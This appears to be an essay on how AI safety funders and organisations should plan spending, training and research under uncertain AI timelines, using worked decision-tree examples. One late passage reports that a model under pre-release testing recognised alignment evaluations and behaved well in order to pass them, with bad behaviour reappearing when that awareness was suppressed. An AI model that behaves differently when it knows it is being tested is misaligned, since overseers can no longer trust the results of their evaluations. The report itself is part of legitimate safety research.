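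The research on games gives alignment planners reason to be wary of plans that depend on a good decision later. Suppose a laboratory intends to keep two research agendas open for three years and then commit to whichever suits the remaining time. If it assumes it will know the deadline by then, it is in the same position as the traveller on the second road. Forecasts may be as uncertain in three years as they are today. The laboratory should score this plan using the choice it would make with the information it can realistically expect to have.

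The same mistake leads planners to overlook the value of better information. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research, such as the METR report that moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts, can act as a signpost. Planners who blend scenario plans or average over clairvoyance give such work no credit for improving later decisions, because they assume those decisions will be perfect anyway.

Testing is harder for alignment planners than for either group of researchers. Frank and his colleagues could check their methods against hundreds of bridge problems with known answers, and Crost and Traeger could compare averaging with a full solution of the same model. Nobody has a record of past AI deadlines to test a planning method on. Planners can still use simple models with invented numbers, but the results will depend on how well those models represent the stakes, the speed of learning and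 what is lost by changing course.

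## How does a blend misallocate spending when the deadline is unknown?

Spending is a good decision to model first because a funder can divide money as finely as it likes and save whatever it doesn't spend. If the deadline comes early, money still in the fund can no longer buy useful alignment work, but a funder that spends most of its money at the start will have little left to spend for years if the deadline comes late.

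### One path through the tree

A decision tree sets out choices and events in the order they happen. With an unknown deadline, the tree branches each year on whether the deadline arrives. If it does, the funder has nothing left to decide, so at any date only one branch still contains a decision. Ten years of waiting produce only 11 possible histories, compared with 1,024 for ten ordinary yes-or-no events, and in all 11 the funder spends the same amounts until the deadline comes. Unless other news arrives, the optimised policy is therefore a fixed schedule with one amount for each year, like the ten-person team's.

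Economists know this problem from the study of personal saving. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) analysed the choices of someone who doesn't know how long they will live. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) reviews the result for a retiree who has a fixed sum of money and no wish to leave a bequest. The retiree should follow one spending path until they die, whenever that happens. The risk of dying works like extra impatience, because the death rate is added to the discount rate.

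For a funder, let x_t be the spending in year t, u(x_t) the research it produces, and S_t the probability that the deadline has not passed by then. Research from year t counts in every scenario with a later deadline, so the expected amount of research that counts is

Σ S_t u(x_t).

As with a budget divided between deadlines, the best plan sets spending so that a little more money has the same expected value, S_t u′(x_t), in every year.

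### A fund with two possible deadlines

Suppose a fund earns no interest and the deadline is equally likely to come after two years or after ten. Each year's spending adds to a stock of research, with logarithmic returns. Only the size of the stock at the deadline matters, so money left over is worth nothing.

S_t is 1 in the first two years and 0.5 in the next eight. With logarithmic returns, the best spending in each year is proportional to S_t. The ten values of S_t add up to 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 6, so the funder should spend a sixth of the fund in each of the first two years and a twelfth in each later year.

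| | Each of years 1–2 | Each of years 3–10 | Total in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the two-year deadline | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Plan for the ten-year deadline | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Blend | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Optimised plan | 16.7% | 8.3% | 33% |

The blend spends almost twice as much in the first two years as it should. The plan for the short deadline spends 50% a year only because no money is needed after the second year, and averaging keeps half of that spending even though the fund may have to last a decade. If the deadline hasn't come after two years, the funder will want to follow the plan for the long deadline and spend 10% of the original fund each year, but there will only be enough left to spend 5%.

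A logarithm has no natural zero, so it makes more sense to measure the loss in money than as a percentage of value. The optimised plan could do as well as the blend with a fund 13% smaller. The plan for the ten-year deadline, which ignores the short deadline altogether, loses the equivalent of only 5% of the fund. Knowing the deadline in advance would be worth as much as having 25% more money. (This is the EVPI, expressed in money.)

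With logarithmic returns, these shares of the original fund would be the same if the fund earned interest. The money set aside for later years would grow until it was spent.

Under the optimised plan, the funder each year divides the remaining money by the expected number of years left in which spending will count, and spends the result. At the start, the expected number is the average of two and ten, or six, so the funder spends a sixth. If the deadline hasn't arrived after two years, eight years remain, so the funder spends an eighth of what is left. The blend's first-year share is the average of 1/2 and 1/10, or 30%. When n is uncertain, the average of 1/n is larger than one divided by the average of n, so with logarithmic returns a blend spends too much in the first year whenever the deadline is uncertain.

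The blend's error grows as the distribution of possible deadlines gets wider. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected time until it arrives is ten years, and the funder should spend 10% of the remaining fund each year. A blend would spend 26% in the first year. Ord's forecast, with its median of about 12 years and its 80% interval from 3 to 100, is wider still. Giving deadlines of 3, 12 and 100 years probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% roughly approximates it. The best first-year share is about 3%, but the blend spends 14%. The 3% is low because this calculation values research a century from now as much as research today, which a funder may not want to do. Even so, someone with very uncertain timelines should be especially wary of averaging spending plans.

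### How quickly returns diminish

The blend loses less value with square-root returns, where a funder has to quadruple a year's budget to double its output. These returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones, so the funder can put more money into the years most likely to count. The best plan spends 50% of the fund in the first two years. The two scenario plans are unchanged, so the blend still spends 60% in those years, but it loses only 0.5% of the value.

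The table covers more general cases, in which output is proportional to spending raised to some power. It also includes a case where returns diminish faster than under a logarithm, with each doubling of a year's budget halving the gap between output and its ceiling. The blend spends 60% in the first two years in every row.

| Returns to a year's spending | Best share for the first two years | Blending loss, as a share of the fund | Extra money that knowing the deadline is worth |
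|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 26% | 32% | 13% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Power of 0.3 | 40% | 5% | 29% |
| Power of 0.5 (square root) | 50% | 1% | 31% |
| Power of 0.8 | 89% | 5% | 21% |

At a power of about 0.61, the blend happens to be exactly right, and above that it spends too slowly. A funder therefore needs some idea of how quickly returns diminish to tell whether a blend spends too fast or too slowly. Of these five cases, knowing the deadline is worth most in the one where the blend does best, so the value of a forecast is again a poor guide to the loss.

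So far the funder has learned only whether the deadline has arrived. Huang and colleagues extended Yaari's problem to a retiree whose risk of dying changes unpredictably, and who can adjust their spending as they learn about it. With logarithmic utility, the prospect of learning more doesn't affect how much the retiree should spend at first. The retiree should spend more at first if marginal utility falls faster than it does with logarithmic utility, and less if it falls more slowly. The effect was fairly small in their numerical examples.

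The same pattern appears in the two-deadline fund. Suppose the funder will learn the true deadline after one year. With logarithmic returns, it should still spend a sixth of the fund in that year, even though the warning is worth as much as a 17% larger fund. With square-root returns, it should spend 20% in the first year instead of 25%. The warning also reduces the loss from blending, because the funder can correct its spending after one year instead of two. With logarithmic returns, that loss falls from 13% of the fund to 5%.

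### Cook and Corlouer's model

The most detailed published model of this problem is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). In the model, a single funder controls all the philanthropic money for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, which earn a return.

Spending builds up two stocks, research and influence over developers. The growth of the research stock is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling the budget makes research grow 1.23 times as fast. For influence, the exponent is 0.2. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it becomes less relevant. Influence loses about a quarter of its value each year because the developers the funder has influence over may fall behind others, and it gets more expensive as more groups compete for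 it.

The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, S. If AI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that things go well is

1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The curve is shaped like an S. Extra work does little at first, then a great deal, and then little again. The model looks for the spending schedule with the highest average chance of success over all arrival dates, after a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

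With the model's power of 0.3 for research, the two-deadline fund would spend 40% in the first two years. But that calculation assumes every addition to research is worth the same, while an S-shaped curve has something like a threshold, below which additions help little. Cook and Corlouer found that a richer funder should spend a larger share of its money each year, because it can quickly reach the steep part of the curve, while a poorer one should save until it can get there. They also found a few cases in which a funder who expects AI soon should still save in case it comes late, which can happen when success is very unlikely at first but a few decades of work could reach the steep part. A blend of a fast plan and a slow plan may not reach the steep part in either scenario, just as neither project was finished when five people worked on each.

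The paper's spending rates are now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital on AI risk each year, and recommended at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases. They assumed a starting fund of $4 billion, about 15% of the wealth they attributed to the effective altruism movement. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks after they published.

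*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an earlier, simpler model and recommends much lower spending rates. Its funder should spend at most 3% a year if the median date is around 2050, 5% if it is only a decade away, and less once the median date has passed. The rates are lower partly because money left over after AI arrives still has value in this model. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, as the two-deadline fund does, and recommended spending a much larger share each decade. A funder with good uses for leftover money would have less reason to rush even if it knew the deadline was near.

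Cook and Corlouer's results also allow a rough comparison of averaging with optimising. They solved the model separately for nine cases, combining three levels of difficulty with median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best spending rates for the years to 2030 ranged from about 5% to 35% a year and averaged about 18%. Cook later looked for simple rules that did best on average when nearly all the inputs, including the timelines, were uncertain. The best rule with a single change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, because the later search used few samples, drew its inputs from different ranges and allowed for a late warning. But the gap is in the same direction as in the two-deadline fund with logarithmic returns, where averaging also spends too much at first.

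### What a warning is worth

The model can include a "fire alarm", a short period before AI arrives when the funder knows AI is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. If the funder can spend 10% of its money over six months, utility (the discounted chance of success) is 36% higher than without a warning. If it can spend 20% over a year, utility is 56% higher. These gains are large given that Cook and Corlouer assumed a dollar would achieve less in the rush than in ordinary times.

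In this model, the chance of a warning is a reason to spend more beforehand, though a funder might expect it to be a reason to save. The result surprised Cook and Corlouer. One likely explanation is their assumption that work after the warning goes faster if the funder already has more research and influence to build on. A funder who waits for the warning before building up research and influence can't have much of either when it comes.

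In a follow-up, Cook used the model to examine how valuable accurate timelines would be, comparing the best plan for short timelines (median 2027) with the best plan for medium timelines (median 2039).

| Plan | Utility if timelines are short | Utility if timelines are medium | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
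| The right plan in each case | 0.213 | 0.172 | 0.1925 |

Switching from the medium plan to the short one raises utility by 20% if timelines are short, and the reverse switch raises it by 35% if timelines are medium. The medium plan is slightly better when the two timelines are equally likely, and the short plan is better only if a funder is more than 56% confident in short timelines.

The last row is the wait-and-see value, which no plan can exceed. At equal odds it is 10% higher than the medium plan's value, so no blend or optimised plan could beat the medium plan by more than that. The limit never exceeds about 11%, whatever the odds. Cook didn't score a blend, and because the chance of success is S-shaped, a blend could do worse than a random choice between the two plans. A funder in this position could therefore reasonably have simply followed the medium plan.

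Cook also ran a second model, in which the scarce resource is general capacity, such as skilled people and trust, instead of money. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on work that helps immediately. At equal odds, the medium plan scores 0.165 and the right plan in each case averages 0.1755, so choosing the right plan each time would raise the score by only about 6%. The short plan is better only if the funder is more than 77% confident in short timelines, because using up capacity early gives up a lot of growth.

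In both models, updating the spending plan gained little or nothing if the funder's confidence in short timelines moved by less than ten percentage points. Larger changes could matter much more, especially for a funder who began nearly certain of the wrong timeline.

### Money for AI safety in 2026

Funders now have far more money for this work than when Cook and Corlouer wrote. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders whose giving totals about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and several of the figures are estimates. The $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

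More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. This was a rapid change of plan from March, when its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations might have more effect in 2027 and 2028.

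How fast the donors are spending down their capital is harder to estimate. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the couple's fortune at $20 billion and their 2025 giving at more than $600 million, or about 3%. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. That would be 10% of $20 billion, but the couple's own rate should be lower because other donors supply part of the money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate", one that would eventually use up their fortune.

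Funders also commit money before the work it pays for is done. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Epoch AI spends its grant evenly and the deadline is two years away, a third of the money will be spent too late. A funder that compares its yearly commitments with an optimised spending plan could therefore overestimate how fast its money is funding work.

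Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to set its budgets by blending. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams work on particular subjects and hedge across timelines. Its CEO describes its traditional method as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money until an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. The optimised plan meets the same condition across years, with each year's return multiplied by the chance that the deadline has not passed.

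### When more money is on the way

Coefficient Giving is speeding up partly because of shorter timelines and the prospect of a wave of new donations. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and that the company will put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

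Only a small part of this may go to AI safety, and it may not come soon. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its new fund, and says much of its safety research will continue in-house. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.2% of the value of its stake.

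Still, the prospect of new money can change how fast a funder should spend its existing money. In the example of the two-deadline fund with logarithmic returns, suppose other donors will add as much money as the fund started with if the deadline hasn't come after two years. The best plan now spends 67% of the original fund in the first two years instead of 33%. The blend rises less, from 60% to 70%, because the plan for the short deadline was already spending everything. The blend is now almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. If the new donors will instead add three times the original fund, the funder should spend all its own money in the first two years, but the blend spends only 90%.

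Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their model handled new donors poorly, since it let money grow only in proportion to what the funder already had. After preliminary experiments, they doubted that correcting this would change their recommendations much. They may have been right for 2022, but the fortunes donors have now pledged are many times larger than the field's yearly spending. A funder today should at least work out what it would do if a tenth of that money came to AI safety and if none did.

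MacAskill and Taylor argue in the Forethought note on leverage that funders working to prevent an AI takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035, later than they recommend for direct work. On short timelines, they expect talent to be scarcer than money, because new projects and new researchers take time to get going and could hardly use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can build up gradually. They may also have a longer period in which they can spend a great deal on AI systems that do research as well as people and remain under human control.

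If MacAskill and Taylor are right, a funder should save somewhat more. If research is worth one and a half times as much under the ten-year deadline as under the two-year one, the best share for the original two-deadline fund to spend in the first two years falls from 33% to 29%. The blend stays at 60%, since neither scenario plan changes. MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, and they wrote it in January 2026, before Coefficient Giving sped up. But $1 billion a year is well below the tens of billions they had in mind, so its faster giving isn't strong evidence against their view.

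A shortage of people also limits how wrong a blend can be. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing limiting its impact. Suppose the funder in the original example can find good uses for no more than 20% of its money in each of the first two years. The plan for the short deadline then spends 40% in total and leaves the rest unused, and the blend spends 30%, close to the best share of 33%. If the funder spreads the remaining money evenly over the later years, the blending loss falls from 13% of the fund to less than 1%. The best plan is unchanged, because it never spent more than 17% in a year.

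## How does a blend misallocate hiring and training?

A funder can save money for later years, but research skills take years to build, so an organisation that wants more experienced researchers in 2029 has to start training them now. The average of two plans may also include half a trainee or half a doctorate, but an organisation can't hire half a person, and half a doctorate may be useless to someone who needs the qualification. And while a funder can cut next year's budget, a laboratory can't easily back out after promising someone a two-year post or persuading them to leave another career.

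### A senior researcher and two trainees

Suppose a senior researcher produces 1 unit of research a year, and the deadline is either two or eight years away. The senior can train a cohort of two people, which takes half of the senior's working time for two years. Afterwards the senior returns to full-time research and each trainee produces half a unit a year, so the group produces 2 units a year.

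If the senior trains a cohort now and the deadline is short, the senior produces only 1 unit, from two years of half-time research. If the deadline is long, the group adds 12 units in the remaining six years, for a total of 13. If the senior never trains anyone, the output is 2 units by the short deadline or 8 by the long one. The senior can also do research for two years and then train a cohort only if AI has not arrived. That yields 2 units if the deadline is short and 2 + 1 + 8 = 11 if it is long.

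| Plan (values per senior) | Deadline in 2 years | Deadline in 8 years | Expected value at a 75% chance of the short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 1 | 13 | 4.00 |
| Never train | 2 | 8 | 3.50 |
| Train only if AI has not arrived after two years | 2 | 11 | 4.25 |
| Blend, never revised | 1.75 | 9.25 | 3.63 |
| Blend, revised after two years | 1.75 | 11.5 | 4.19 |

Compared with never training, starting now loses 1 unit if the deadline is short and gains 5 if it is long, so it is better if the chance of a short deadline is below 83%. But the senior may be able to wait and train later. Compared with waiting, starting now still loses 1 unit if the deadline is short but gains only 2 if it is long, so it is best only if the chance of a short deadline is below 67%. A planner who overlooks this option would start training too early when the chance is between 67% and 83%.

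At 75%, the blend has one senior in four train a cohort now while the other three do research. If nobody revises this plan, it yields 3.63 units per senior, less than if all four had started training immediately. Nine-tenths of the loss comes from the three who never train anyone, because they are following a plan that ends after two years. If they start cohorts once the short deadline has passed, the yield rises to 4.19. The rest of the loss comes from the senior who started training too early.

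This division needs at least four seniors. To follow the blend, a lone senior would have to train the cohort at a quarter of the normal pace, using an eighth of the working week. The trainees would finish after eight years, right at the long deadline, and the plan would be worth 3.06 units, less than any value in the table. If the senior speeds up the training after two years and the trainees have stayed, the plan is again worth 4.19 units. If they have left and the senior has to start over with new ones, it is worth 4.00.

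The dilemma exists only because training is slow. If it took one year instead of two, training now would yield 2.5 units by the short deadline and 14.5 by the long one, more than the alternatives in both cases. Both scenario plans would then be to train now, and the blend would be exactly right. The same holds for any training shorter than 16 months. A reply to *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests that people overestimate how many years of experience they need. It cites a few researchers who made useful contributions within their first year, although they generally already had a background in AI. An organisation should therefore find out how long its training takes before weighing up timelines.

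### How much can a planner learn in time?

Once two years have passed without transformative AI, the senior in this example can revise the plan without a forecast. A forecast before then could help more, but Ord doubts that the uncertainty will resolve before events are under way.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts partly support Ord. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which was too wide for an organisation to schedule its hiring around.

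Yet the forecasts have moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top human experts moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents were improving at coding faster than expected. In November the group shortened its timelines sharply again.

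A forecast can be useful without settling the date if it changes what the planner should do. Suppose the senior gives the short deadline a 75% chance, and a coming report is equally likely to change this to 60% or 90%. At 60% the senior should train now, which is worth 5.8 units, and at 90% the senior should wait, which is worth 2.9. The average is 4.35, which is 0.10 units more than the senior could expect without the report, so the report is worth 0.10. Knowing the true deadline would be worth 0.50. If the report could change the chance only to 70% or 80%, the senior would wait either way, and the report would be worth nothing.

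For the same reason, two people can disagree about timelines and still agree about training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If 2029 is the short deadline, seniors should train now at any probability up to 67%, which includes both 20% and 50%. Kokotajlo's own estimate may well be above 67%, since he expects superintelligence in 2027. A blend would move people between training and research every time the odds changed.

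### Deciding in advance when to change course

Planners can change course too often if they react to each new forecast, or too late if they wait to be sure. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how opinion swung towards short timelines in early 2025, then later that year towards dates even further away than before. After people revised their timelines in November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that many of the revisions should have come months earlier, but also worried that some people were now overreacting.

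One remedy is to set a dated trigger by writing down in advance a date, what to look for by then, and what to do if it has happened. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe should pause and seriously reconsider that focus if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine compared this to a collective version of a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. The proposal has a date and an action, but Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "much as it did". The test may also prove little, because someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is 2031 already expects it to feel a few years off in 2028 and so would have little reason to change their mind.

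A better trigger is an observation that is much more likely under one deadline than under the other. Kokotajlo's method could supply some. He writes a detailed scenario with dates, later checks how fast real events are following it, and adjusts his forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. A laboratory could decide to start no more two-year cohorts if the pace is above some level on a given date, and to start one if it is below another.

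Triggers for unlikely events can be worth writing too. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. A laboratory that had written a trigger for a factor of 1.5 would have known at once what to do, though only because METR had investigated inside Anthropic.

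Triggers tied to observed progress also offer some protection when forecasters share a bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. A planner who believes this bias continues should correct the forecast now rather than wait for the next revision.

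The threshold for stopping should usually differ from the threshold for starting. Suppose the senior is halfway through training a cohort. Finishing the training yields another 0.5 units if the deadline is one year away and 12.5 if it is seven years away. If the senior stops and the trainees leave, these become 1 unit and 10, because a new cohort has to start from the beginning later. Stopping is better only if the chance of the short deadline is above 83%. So the senior should start a cohort if that chance is below 67%, but abandon one halfway through only if it rises above 83%. While the chance stays between those figures, the senior has no reason to change plans. If the trainees could pause and return with nothing lost, both thresholds would be 67%.

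Review dates also have to fit the hiring calendar. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people entering the field, explains that most training programmes open applications only briefly, once or twice a year. By October 2026, many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed to applicants. An applicant who reviews their plans in December may have to wait months to act on them, so the review should come just before applications open.

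### Is it easier to move from short plans to long ones?

Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people can move from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans more easily than the other way round, because if timelines turn out to be long, there is time to work out a new strategy. If so, short-timeline plans have more option value, which is a reason to start with them.

In the training example, Delaney is right that switching from research to training is easier than the reverse. A senior who starts with research and learns after two years that the deadline is long can still get 11 of the possible 13 units. A senior who starts with training gets 1 of the possible 2 units if the deadline is short, and can't make up the loss. Even with a warning after one year, the senior who started with training would get 1.5 of the 2 units (75%), while the one who started with research would get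 12 of the 13 (92%).

However, expected value depends on units, not percentages. Starting with research loses 2 units if the deadline is long, and starting with training loses 1 if it is short. At even odds, the senior should start with training, which has an expected value of 7 units, against 6.5 for research, even though research is easier to switch out of. Delaney's argument justifies starting with research only if the short deadline is likely enough, or if a late start loses few units.

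Delaney makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community. Delay does more harm there because growth compounds. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown 10–25% a year. At those rates, a similar community that starts two years late is 17–36% smaller at any later date, and one that doubles every two years is half the size. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, and a burst of recruiting in the last two years could hardly have replaced the first 15.

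Delay matters much less for a single cohort than for a community in which each cohort trains the next. An organisation could reasonably postpone a single cohort and still start building the community now.

### A student's choice

In 2026 a first-year university student published a calculation for a similar choice, between a "sprint" into technical alignment research at once and staying in education to build foundations. The student valued the sprint at 5 units if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, and the slower path at 0 if they were short and 50 if they were medium. At even odds, the expected value is 3.5 for the sprint and 25 for the slower path. The sprint has the higher expected value only if the chance of short timelines is above about 91%.

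The student was right to compare the options by scoring each one over both timelines. A blend would have done worse. Splitting time equally between the two paths would yield 14.25 units if half an education were worth half as much as a whole one, and 1.75 if it were worth nothing.

But the calculation leaves out the option of sprinting first and returning to education if AI has not arrived. Suppose that option is worth 5 units under short timelines and 40 under medium ones, because starting late loses a fifth of the slower path's value. The break-even chance of short timelines then falls from 91% to 67%. At even odds the slower path is still worth more, 25 units against 22.5, but at a 75% chance of short timelines sprinting first is worth more, 13.75 against 12.5. As with the senior researcher, leaving out the option to change course later makes the long investment look safer than it is.

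The answer also depends heavily on the value of 50 assigned to the slower path under medium timelines. If that value were 10, the original break-even chance would be 62%. The student called the numbers made up and told readers to substitute their own. Readers who do so should put most of their effort into estimating this value and how much of it a late starter could still get.

Doctoral students may be able to change direction more easily than a five-year project suggests. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Phillip Isola (2026) tells students worried about starting one that their job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, and that if the frontier changes, they get to change with it. This makes a doctorate less of a commitment to one subject, but it doesn't shorten the degree. For someone with a three-year deadline, a doctorate is worth starting only if the research is useful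 before the degree is finished.

### One person and a whole field

A field with hundreds of people can carry out a blend without anyone splitting their time, since 60% of them can work towards one deadline and 40% towards another. But these shares don't specify who should do which work. Delaney argues that people should specialise even if they all share the same beliefs about timelines. Those already working at leading AI developers or in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and secondary-school students should focus on longer ones.

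Suppose two people can each prepare for a short or a long deadline, and their preparation counts only if that deadline occurs. A laboratory employee can contribute 4 units by preparing for the short deadline or 1 by preparing for the long one. A school student can contribute nothing by the short deadline but 3 units by the long one. At even odds, the pair's expected contribution is 3.5 units if each prepares for the deadline that suits them, 0.5 if they swap, and 2 if both divide their time equally. All three arrangements match the blend's shares, since each puts half of the pair's total time into each deadline.

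If the chance of the short deadline rises to 80%, the best assignment stays the same and is worth 3.8 units. The blend would now have the student spend 60% of their time preparing for the short deadline, even though they can't contribute anything by then, and the total would be 3.44 units. A field whose members differ this much should change its division of labour less often than it changes its forecasts.

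The same reasoning applies to appeals for everyone to change plans at once. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) responded to METR's report by arguing that most nontechnical people in AI safety should move to work that could bring about a pause or a much slower pace of development within 6 to 12 months, mainly by persuading AI companies directly or lobbying the government of California. Jurkovic also wanted some technical people to keep working on alignment and control. Moving to pause or slowdown work could be the best choice for someone with the right contacts even if the chance of such an early deadline is well below half, but someone who would need a year to become useful could be making a poor choice even if the chance is well above half.

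One person's best choice also depends on what others choose. According to a reply to the career guide for safety researchers, one more researcher seems more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. If thousands of students take the slower path, each will graduate into a more crowded field, and the 50 units in the student's calculation will shrink. According to another reply, the most valuable plan may be to join or build a team, even if that doesn't maximise the person's own contribution.

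A field has no reason to divide people who are alike when each adds as much as the last. In the training example at 75%, all four seniors should wait. But this changes if one of them can learn something that helps the others. A further reply to the guide argues that a person's plan affects how accurate their later estimates will be, and that someone who plans as if the date were certain ignores this. Suppose one senior trains a cohort now, and the experience lets the other three train theirs in a year and a half instead of two. The four then average 4.33 units, more than the 4.25 they would average if all waited. The revised blend divides them the same way, but here the reason is what the first senior learns, and that reason would be just as good if the odds were somewhat different.

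### AI workers at short notice

Lead times would matter less if organisations could use AI systems instead of new staff. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor expect that once AI can do a particular job, an organisation can employ as many equally skilled AI workers as it likes, with no recruitment costs. A laboratory could then buy research labour within days, if it could get the computing power.

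The value of training depends on whether AI replaces the trainees or makes them more productive. Suppose that under the long deadline, AI systems can do everything the trainees do, at little cost, from the fifth year on. Trainees who start now are then useful for only two years, and they produce 2 units of work in return for the 1 unit of research the senior gave up to train them. Training a later cohort is not worthwhile. The senior should train now only if the chance of the short deadline is below 50%, compared with 67% before.

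Now suppose that from the fifth year AI triples what each trained person produces. By the long deadline, training now yields 29 units, waiting two years to train yields 27, and never training yields 16. This makes training much more valuable but no more urgent. Starting now still gains 2 units over waiting if the deadline is long and loses 1 if it is short, so the threshold remains 67%. The AI systems add the same amount to both plans because the cohort is ready when they arrive either way.

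Isola's advice to doctoral students suggests that some skills will stay scarce. Isola expects people to want humans in the loop who deeply understand each part of a problem, and thinks AI tools will only somewhat shorten the time it takes to become an expert. If so, AI labour would remove the lead time for routine research, but training people to direct and check that research would still take time. An organisation could then train fewer people and focus their training on judgment and supervision instead of the tasks that AI is likely to take over first.

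Planners can also count on AI labour least when the deadline is early. MacAskill and Taylor expect short timelines to leave little time to use AI workers under human control before much more powerful AI arrives. An organisation preparing for a two-year deadline therefore has to rely mostly on people who are already trained.

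## How does a blend misallocate research effort?

Trained researchers still have to choose between alignment research that can produce useful results within months and research that may need decades. If a laboratory's plan for a short deadline contained only quick research and its plan for a long deadline contained only slow research, the blend would divide staff between the two in proportion to the probability of each deadline. With logarithmic returns, this division would be right if each kind of research were useless under the other deadline. But research often keeps part of its value under a deadline it wasn't meant for.

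### Quick and slow research

Anthropic researchers did some quick research while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When the researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern.

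Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* holds this work up as an example. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. The DeepMind team used to pursue the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, which is much slower work, but has moved to problems where it can measure its progress on today's models. It changed partly because it thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that is useful by then. But the slow progress of reverse-engineering had also disappointed the team, and it would want fast feedback even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this pragmatic style.

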